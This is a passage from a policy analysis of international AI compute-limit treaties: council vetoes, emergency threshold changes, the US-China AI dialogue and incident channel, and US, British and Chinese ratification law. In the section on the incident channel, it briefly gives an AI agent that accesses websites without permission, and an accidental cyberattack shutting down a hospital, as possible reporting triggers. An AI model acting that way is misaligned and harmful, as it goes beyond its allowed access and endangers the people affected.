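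Under that reading, the numbers are easy to change, but almost everything else is very hard to change. For example, the agency may restrict how fast chips run, but only to help inspectors distinguish permitted uses from banned training. A cap on how many copies of an existing model a company can run would serve a new purpose, so any member could block it. Any member could also block a change to the council's voting rules, including a member that had benefited from those rules.

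A country that lost a vote could not easily leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, let the agency remove or disable all its large chip clusters. After it left, the other members could still use force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Unlike Japan after it left the whaling convention, the country could not resume what the treaty had banned. These terms make the treaty harder to sign, because the United States would be giving as few as six other governments power over its AI industry, with no practical way to take it back.

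### A veto for Washington and Beijing

The coalition agreement deals with that problem by giving the largest AI powers control. Its Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say any agreement needs both countries, and that it is more flexible if fewer governments are needed to modify it. A Coalition Technical Body, also under a Director-General, would do the specialist work.

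The technical body may change the training limits, but any council member can veto its decisions. The council's own decisions require consensus. It isn't entirely clear which rule applies to an ordinary change in the limits. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that both governments must approve them. But the notes describe a body that makes quick decisions, which stand unless somebody vetoes them.

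The difference would matter if one government stopped responding, as Russia did in New START's commission. Its absence could keep the old threshold in place if changes need approval, but not if they take effect unless a government vetoes them.

The draft is clearer about emergency changes, which end after 30 days unless the council approves them. Suppose the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on 1 March after an alarming test, and China neither approves nor objects. On 31 March the threshold returns to 10^24, even if the test result is still as alarming. A safer default would keep the lower threshold until both governments agreed to lift it, though they might then hesitate to give the Director-General this emergency power at all.

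The veto also applies to increases. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until conditions are much safer, potentially for decades. They suggest that one condition for lifting them could be that researchers have had years of success at making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. But they leave the exact conditions open, so either government could keep the ban at 10^24 FLOP indefinitely by disputing whether the research was good enough.

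The American or Chinese government could also tighten the rules in practice without the other's consent. An inspector from each country must approve every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons for refusing. If China told its inspectors to reject everything above 10^23, that would become the real limit in every member country, including for a French hospital or an Indian university, even though the formal limit would still be 10^24. The United States could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, and that threat might discourage China, but neither government could force the other to approve a run.

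The technical body can also tighten the rules in two other ways. It maintains a list of permitted training methods for runs in this range and can prohibit a method by removing it from the list. It can also pause a "class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. A pause on all runs above 5 × 10^23 FLOP would halve the limit for as long as the technical body thought necessary, without the 30-day expiry. Either government could presumably veto either measure.

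The council could change a limit in an afternoon if it had two members that wanted the same thing, but each additional member would bring another veto. If each government independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a change, two governments would both approve it 81 percent of the time, and five would all approve it only 59 percent of the time. Treaty members outside the council would have no vote. They might accept this in return for access to chips, but they would have little reason to trust that the limits were set with their interests in mind.

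### Limits in other proposals

Other proposals set different limits and say less about how to vote on them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggests caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's and close to the outside estimate of Claude Mythos's training compute. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes several compute thresholds that an international body would lower as algorithms improve.

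| Proposal | Limits | How the numbers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Book treaty | No training above 10^24 FLOP or post-training above 10^23; agency's permission needed above 10^22 | Majority of a 15-country council; the Director-General alone for 30 days |
| Coalition agreement | The same numbers; permission from American and Chinese inspectors needed above 10^22 | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto; the Director-General alone for 30 days |
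| *A Narrow Path* | Several compute thresholds, with stricter rules at higher levels | An international body lowers them |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | No treaty clause, since it is an essay |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not affect most developers at first, and the main task would be to lower it as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap would have to fall to about 10^24 within a little over six years to keep banning the same capabilities. MIRI's ban starts at 10^24, so its council would have fewer cuts to make but would have to persuade developers to give up training runs they already do.

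### Reporting first, limits later

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their full agreement, so they suggest reaching it in stages. It would start with transparency and trust-building measures and add more substantial steps as political support grows. They note that arms control has usually developed this way. The book treaty's drafters were less keen on small first steps because they thought the situation was already too dangerous to wait for more evidence.

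The full agreement could also benefit from an earlier reporting stage. Its ban has no phase-in period, but members have 120 days after it takes effect to find their chip clusters and move them to declared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half of peak speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. During those 120 days, the ban would apply to many machines that inspectors hadn't yet counted. If governments had already spent a year reporting their chips, inspectors could start with a list of them.

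As Scher and colleagues summarise the plan, moving to the next stage depends on political will, so agreeing to exchange reports doesn't commit a government to a cap. This makes the first stage easier to accept, but it also means governments could exchange reports for ten years without ever adopting a cap.

Alternatively, governments can agree on the later stages at the beginning, as the original Montreal Protocol did with its 50 percent cut. A compute treaty could require reports in its first three years and then impose a cap of 10^26 FLOP unless two-thirds of the members voted against it. Governments would have time to build an inspection system, and a single member couldn't stop the cap by refusing to negotiate.

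However, the cap would take effect three years after governments sign. If it equals the largest training run at signing, 10^26 FLOP, and the largest run would otherwise grow fourfold a year, that run would be 64 times the cap by the time it applied. Developers would have to use far less compute than they had expected, and they would lobby hard for the vote to stop the cap.

Negotiators could tie the second stage to a condition instead of a date. For example, the cap could begin once inspectors had located 95 percent of the world's AI chips. This would avoid limits that nobody could check, but a government that disliked the cap could delay it by stalling the count. Also setting a date by which the cap must begin would reduce the incentive to stall.

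Some plans set the limit first. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would ban systems above an agreed amount of compute and leave the creation of an enforcement agency to further negotiations. In Aguirre's example, the US government first asks companies to halt runs that might exceed his cap, and an international agreement follows. Starting with a limit gains time if the danger is close, but it also means relying on self-reported totals when the temptation to cheat is strongest.

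### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are still exchanging information. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The next day China's State Council confirmed the arrangement but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

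The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of talks in September. The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

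The incident channel will need its own reporting threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

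These triggers would produce very different numbers of alerts. An agent that broke into a Chinese company's website and did no damage would count under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. The domestic rules also determine how quickly an alert can arrive. Because California usually gives developers 15 days to report, a government relying on their reports might not be able to warn the other for two weeks.

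Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This limit is very loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a text, either government could reinterpret the promise without telling the other.

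Trump's position is unclear. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). But VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include an international agency with power over American training runs. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

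The two governments are also competing over the chips that a compute treaty would have to count. Three days before the September summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He still sees some value in the talks because they could help each government understand the risks.

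Exchanging testing methods may help any later limit the most. MIRI's drafts assume that officials will lower the ban's threshold when tests show that smaller models have become dangerous. If American and Chinese evaluators had already run the same tests on the same open-weight models, their governments would be less likely to argue about whether a result was alarming and could spend the 30 days of an emergency change deciding how to respond.

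## When does a changed limit need ratification?

If a compute treaty lets a council or commission lower the training cap, international law doesn't require the parties to ratify the new number, because they agreed to that procedure when they ratified the treaty. If the treaty doesn't include such a procedure, changing the cap means amending the treaty, and each party has to consent again. In the United States, the answer also depends on the Senate, which has tried to keep control over later changes, and on Congress, which may have to pass a law before the new limit binds American companies.

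### The default rules

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets general rules for how states make, interpret and change treaties. The United States never ratified it, but American lawyers often cite it as a statement of customary law. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. The rules for making a new treaty apply to the amendment "except in so far as the treaty may otherwise provide", so a treaty's own amendment procedure takes priority.

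The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not make ratification compulsory. Under Article 11, a state can consent by signing, exchanging letters or ratifying, or by "any other means if so agreed". Unusual methods are therefore valid if the parties have agreed to them. Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that a vote is enough to make an adjustment binding, and members of the whaling convention agreed to be bound by an amendment unless they object within 90 days.

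When a treaty with several parties has no amendment procedure, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies one. Every party must be notified of the proposal and may join the negotiations, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Suppose the United States, China and Britain agree to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and only the United States and China later ratify a cut to 10^25. The lower cap then applies between those two, while the old one still applies between each of them and Britain. An American training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would violate the United States' obligation to China but not its obligation to Britain.

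The United States and China could also make a side agreement under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, without amending the treaty for everyone. Unless the treaty provides for such agreements or prohibits them, they must leave the other parties' rights intact and be compatible with the treaty's purpose. A lower cap for the two countries would easily meet these conditions, but a higher one, say 10^27 FLOP, probably would not, because Britain presumably accepted the treaty partly for protection from other countries' very large training runs.

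### Interpretation or amendment?

The parties can also agree on what their treaty already means. Article 31 requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take later agreements of this kind into account, along with any later practice that shows what the parties agree it means. Such an agreement usually needs no ratification, so governments have a reason to describe a change as an interpretation.

Suppose a treaty limits "training compute" without defining it, and the parties later agree that the term includes reinforcement learning. That is a plausible reading, even though it makes the cap stricter for some developers. If they agreed to read "10^26" as 10^25, they would be amending the treaty, because nobody could get that meaning from the text.

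Koplow (1992), in *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment*, describes states as free under international law to alter their commitments in any manner, provided they are "reasonably clear about what they are doing" and each agrees to the result or at least acquiesces in it. American and Chinese delegates could meet both conditions by signing a paper that lowers a cap. If China did several runs slightly above the cap and the United States did not complain, the change would be much less clear, because American officials might have missed the runs.

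These conditions help show whether two countries have changed their commitments, but not whose approval each government needed at home. Koplow, an American law professor, predicted that this domestic question would cause the next constitutional fight over arms control. The disputes over the ABM Treaty and the European flank map followed within five years of his prediction.

A government usually can't reject a change on the grounds that it broke its own approval rules in accepting it. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the violation was obvious to other states and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. So if an American delegate accepted a lower cap without asking the Senate, China might have a fair claim that the United States had agreed to it.

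### Three kinds of American agreement

An American president can conclude an international agreement in three main ways:

| Form | Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | New START, approved by 71 votes to 26 in 2010 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by passing a law | The SALT I interim agreement on nuclear missiles, 1972 |
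| Executive agreement | The president alone | The "hot line" agreement with the Soviet Union, 1963 |

With 97 senators voting, New START needed 65 votes and received 71. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. A compute agreement might therefore have majority support in both houses and still fail as a treaty.

The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress may pass a law authorising the president to make substantial changes to a ratified treaty, including an arms control treaty, as long as the other parties consent. The change does not have to go back to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. The National Security Council's legal adviser had asked the department about this that year, while Congress was arguing with President Clinton about the ABM Treaty.

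The argument relies on powers that Congress already has. Congress can override a treaty within the United States by passing a later law. It can declare war, which may end treaties, and it can make peace, as it did in 1921 when it ended the war with Germany by joint resolution after the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. The lawyers reasoned that if Congress can do all this, it can also let the president negotiate a new limit.

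This opinion is persuasive, but it comes from the president's own lawyers, not a court. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar whom the opinion cites, had argued a year earlier that some agreements must go through the Senate as treaties. Most of the opinion's examples are new agreements rather than changes to existing ones. One exception is President Eisenhower's 1953 decision to give up American rights over some Japanese islands, which changed an existing treaty. Congress approved that change only by implication, seven years later.

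The lawyers didn't decide how far a president could go without approval from either the Senate or Congress. In a footnote, they suggested that a president who can end a treaty alone can probably also release the United States from particular affirmative duties under it, but that this wouldn't let him increase the country's duties alone. By that reasoning, a president could more easily stop sending China reports on American training runs than agree to report smaller ones.

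A president can avoid choosing between these forms by making a political commitment instead, as President Obama did with the Iran deal. Such a commitment isn't legally binding, so changing it doesn't require ratification, but the next president can also drop it.

### Is a compute limit an arms limit?

A federal law, 22 U.S.C. § 2573, limits how the president can make some arms agreements. No action under any Act may oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation authorising the action. Congress wrote the original version in 1961, before limits on AI training runs were under discussion.

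A reporting threshold almost certainly falls outside this law, since a developer that files a notice can still go ahead with its run. A cap on commercial developers is harder to classify. It doesn't directly limit the armed forces, and a data centre full of chips isn't an armament in the usual sense. But the military buys AI from private companies, so a limit on their models also limits what it can buy. If that made the cap arms control, an agreement on steel or satellites might count too, which seems too broad a reading.

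The law is more likely to apply if a cap covers the government's own computers, as MIRI's ban would. Whether such a cap is "militarily significant" depends on the military's plans. A cap of 10^28 FLOP might not affect any of its projects for several years, while a cap of 10^24 could stop it from training an advanced model. A cap could therefore be insignificant when the Senate approves it and become significant after it is lowered a few times.

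If the Senate approved a treaty with a power to lower the cap, the president could argue that each later reduction is already "pursuant to the treaty-making power". This argument is strong if the treaty states how low the cap can go, but weaker if the power is unlimited. A president might also claim to be acting under the Constitution rather than an Act, in which case the restriction might not apply. Congress could settle most of this in advance by specifying in the treaty's implementing law which reductions it authorises.

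### Conditions the Senate attaches

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control Ratification* explains that the Senate can amend a treaty's text or add reservations, which change American obligations and must be submitted to the other parties. The Senate can also add understandings and declarations. Senators have used these tools to control what happens after ratification.

When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required an American representative to vote on every proposed amendment at an amendment conference, so the United States can't miss its chance to block one. It also required the president to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate for consent. Additions to the lists of chemicals require only notice to Congress, so the conditions match the convention's own division between amendments and technical changes.

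With New START the Senate went further. Goldsmith and Rabkin, two law professors, had warned that the treaty's commission would let the American and Russian governments in effect amend it without the Senate. The final resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), responded to this concern in several ways:

- The president had to consult two senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before the commission considered certain proposals, and discuss whether each one was really an amendment.
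- Any new limit on missile defences would need the Senate's consent, even if the commission had agreed to it. So would a limit on research into long-range non-nuclear weapons.
- If Russia built missiles that launched from trains, the commission could work out how the treaty applied to them. But an agreement that created "substantive rights or obligations that differ significantly" from the existing ones would count as an amendment.

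Goldsmith had worked on questions like these as head of the Justice Department office that wrote the 1996 opinion. In Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, he called the restrictions in the committee's draft "extraordinary" and in some respects unprecedented. But the consultation rule gave the two senators no veto, because the president could disagree if they told him a proposal was an amendment.

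The understandings on missile defences, non-nuclear weapons and trains had more force abroad because the Senate required the president to include them in the document he exchanged with Russia. If an American delegate had later accepted a limit on missile defences, Russia could hardly have claimed not to know that the Senate had to approve it. That would have made it easier for the United States to disown the deal under the Vienna Convention's rule on obvious violations.

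The resolution also contained declarations, which only express the Senate's intent. In one, the Senate declared that further militarily significant arms reductions "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power". But the 1961 law allows Congress to authorise them by statute as well, and the Senate can't repeal a statute with a declaration.

A Senate resolution that requires American delegates to consult senators 15 days before voting on a new limit could conflict with a compute treaty designed to change limits quickly. Under MIRI's book treaty, the council votes on a new training limit if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, so an American delegate would have to miss the vote or break the Senate's condition. The Senate could avoid this by approving a range in advance. For example, it could let the president accept any training cap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP after a phone call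 to the committee, and require Senate consent for anything lower.

### The methyl bromide case

American courts considered the status of a treaty body's decisions in a case about methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil before planting. In 1997 the Montreal Protocol's parties adjusted the treaty so that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on at their meetings.

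The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. In March 2004 the parties allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and 1,283 were to come from existing stocks. They also asked each country to take its stocks into account and to recall an earlier decision. Under that decision, a country should allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and it had taken all feasible steps to use less.

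The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued because American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the whole exemption, and the agency was letting other users draw on those stocks too. The group's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against NRDC. It held that the treaty parties' decisions "are not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts couldn't enforce them. The treaty contained only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions, so the later decisions filled a gap in the text rather than interpreting it.

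The judges also worried that if the decisions were law, Congress had unconstitutionally either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed countries to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, under which delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think that American law had changed. The court chose to treat the ozone decisions as political commitments, so it did not have to decide whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional.

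*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, almost immediately questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. A decision can bind the United States internationally even if no American judge will enforce it. The Justice Department's 1996 opinion makes the same distinction for treaties, which create duties between countries and sometimes, separately, rules for domestic courts.

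The critics have a good case on the tonnage itself. The treaty bans production except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" it. If the United States had produced 9,000 tonnes of new methyl bromide for 2005, the treaty itself would have banned the amount above the permitted tonnage. The court did not have to decide that question, because the EPA had stayed within the tonnage and the dispute was over the conditions attached to it.

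The ruling was also narrow. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, which Congress had expressly included in its definition of the Montreal Protocol. One of the judges, Harry Edwards, called the holding "precise and limited". He contrasted it with a 1975 case about airline passengers whom terrorists attacked while they were waiting to board, in which a court used a later agreement between airlines to work out whether the word "embarking" in a treaty covered those passengers. An American court can thus use a later agreement to interpret an unclear word in a treaty, but it might not be able to rely on one that adds a new condition.

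This is a reason to write the adjustment power into the text of a compute treaty and have Congress recognise that power by name. A council's decision to lower a cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would then resemble the 1997 adjustment more than the 2004 exemption.

### From the country to the company

Even a valid adjustment may not legally bind companies. Some treaties take effect in American courts directly, while others need a law to carry them out. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) involved the second kind. The International Court of Justice had told the United States to review the convictions of several Mexican citizens. The Supreme Court agreed that the country had an international duty to comply, but held that the ruling didn't bind Texas without a law from Congress and that President George W. Bush couldn't make it binding by himself.

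Suppose the parties to a compute treaty lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP on 1 July, but American law still allows 10^26. If an American company completes a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in August, the United States has broken the treaty even though the company has broken no American law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention prevents the United States from using its domestic law as an excuse.

Congress can write the domestic law in several ways. It can put the cap in the statute, which means passing another statute for each change. It can refer to the treaty's cap as the parties adjust it, or tell an agency to issue a matching rule, as section 606 of the Clean Air Act does for ozone. It can also refer to the treaty as it stood on a certain date. For methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow a schedule "not more stringent than" the one in force on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later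 chosen an earlier deadline, that law would not have let the EPA impose it.

An automatic reference to later adjustments would be the quickest method but also the most exposed to the D.C. Circuit's objection, because the legal limit on an American company could change through a vote that the United States lost. Giving an agency the final decision is safer. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The court used that test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company calculates the fund's needs, but the court was satisfied that a federal agency makes the final decision.

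A compute law could work similarly. The treaty council would propose a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the Department of Commerce would take public comments and adopt the cap if it met standards set by Congress, such as a finding that smaller models had become dangerous. Congress could state how low the cap may go. It should also explicitly give the department the power to adopt new caps, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency.

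The drawback is delay. If the department took nine months to finish a rule, the United States would be in breach for most of that time unless the treaty allowed for the delay. A Montreal adjustment enters into force six months after notice, which gives agencies some time to act. A 30-day emergency change like the one in MIRI's drafts would end before an ordinary American rule could take effect, so Congress would have to authorise temporary rules without the usual comment period.

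### Britain and China

In Britain, the government negotiates treaties, but under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 it must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government must explain why it wants to go ahead and then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block ratification by repeating this indefinitely. The House of Lords can only make the government give its reasons.

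The British law deals with adjustments more directly than American law. It excludes a decision made under a treaty from this procedure unless the decision amends or replaces part of the treaty. A new meter standard from a compute commission would be excluded, but a lower cap might not be if the treaty's text contains the cap and describes the change as an amendment. As in the United States, companies would normally have a new duty only once domestic law imposed it.

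In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements, while the State Council approves some less important ones. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires broadly the same process for amending a treaty as for concluding it. If the Standing Committee had ratified a compute treaty, it would therefore normally need to approve an amendment too. The committee usually meets every two months and rarely goes against the government, so China could formally approve an amendment much faster than the United States. This might give China an advantage in negotiations, since its delegates could promise approval with more confidence than American ones.

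### Four changes to an imaginary treaty

Suppose the Senate has approved a treaty between the United States, China, Britain and several other countries. The treaty requires governments to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to one another and to forbid runs above 10^27. A commission can change technical details that don't affect "substantive rights or obligations", a phrase from New START. Congress has passed a law requiring the Department of Commerce to carry out the treaty.

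**A new reporting form.** The commission wants governments to split each run's total into pre-training and later stages. None of the countries needs to ratify this, because they already have to report the total and the new form only adds detail. As a federal agency, the Department of Commerce would still normally have to take public comments on the form and get approval from the White House budget office before it could require companies to fill it in.

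The answer would be less clear if the form also asked for a model's source code. Inspectors might find the code useful, but a government that had agreed to disclose a number would now have to disclose a trade secret, so the commission would have trouble treating the change as a technical detail.

If the treaty lets the commission change the reporting threshold, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP doesn't need ratification. The law on arms limits doesn't apply either, since every run remains legal. Without such a clause, the cut is better seen as changing a substantive obligation, because a government that could keep a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP secret would now have to tell its rivals about it. The commission could still argue that the cut only keeps the threshold up to date as algorithms improve.

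The governments could get most of the benefit without changing the treaty. Each could lower its domestic threshold, if its own law allowed this, and pass on the extra reports voluntarily. In the United States, this would depend on whether Congress had let the Department of Commerce choose a threshold below the treaty's and share companies' confidential data abroad. The arrangement would also be easy to end, because China, for example, could stop sending the extra reports without breaking the treaty.

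The imaginary commission clearly can't cut the training limit from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, because that would forbid runs that the treaty allows. The parties would have to amend the treaty, and the new limit would bind only those that accepted it. In the United States, the president could ask the Senate to consent to the amendment. According to the Justice Department's opinion, he could instead ask both houses to pass a law, though some senators would probably object.

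If the treaty had allowed the limit to be lowered as far as 10^26, the original ratification would be enough, and the Senate's consent would be hard to dispute. A power to lower the limit with no minimum would be easier to challenge. Senators could claim that they had approved a limit on a few enormous runs, not a ban on most advanced AI research. A company with a run of 5 × 10^26 already under way would have a strong reason to challenge the Department of Commerce's rule in court, and could cite the D.C. Circuit's concerns about delegation.

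**A first limit on deployment capacity.** Suppose the parties want to stop any developer from using more than 10^21 FLOP/s to run finished models. The treaty doesn't cover running models, so this new obligation would need an amendment and new consent. The Department of Commerce would also need a new law if the existing one covered only training. In Britain the amendment would go before Parliament, and in China it would probably go to the Standing Committee.

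The commission might try to reach part of the same result by interpreting "training" to include the compute used for customer conversations that developers train models on. That interpretation could be argued for conversations a company generates mainly for training. But if the commission counted every customer's request because the company might someday train on it, popular models would soon exceed the limit on training runs, and the commission would in effect have created a deployment limit without an amendment.

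The American law on arms limits is also more likely to apply to limits on deployment than to limits on training. In a war, the armed forces might want to run millions of copies of a model to plan operations, find weaknesses in enemy software or control drones. A cap on the chips available for this could easily be militarily significant. Negotiators could exempt military use, which would make the agreement easier to approve in Washington, but the United States and China would then each have to trust that the other wasn't moving commercial work onto military computers.
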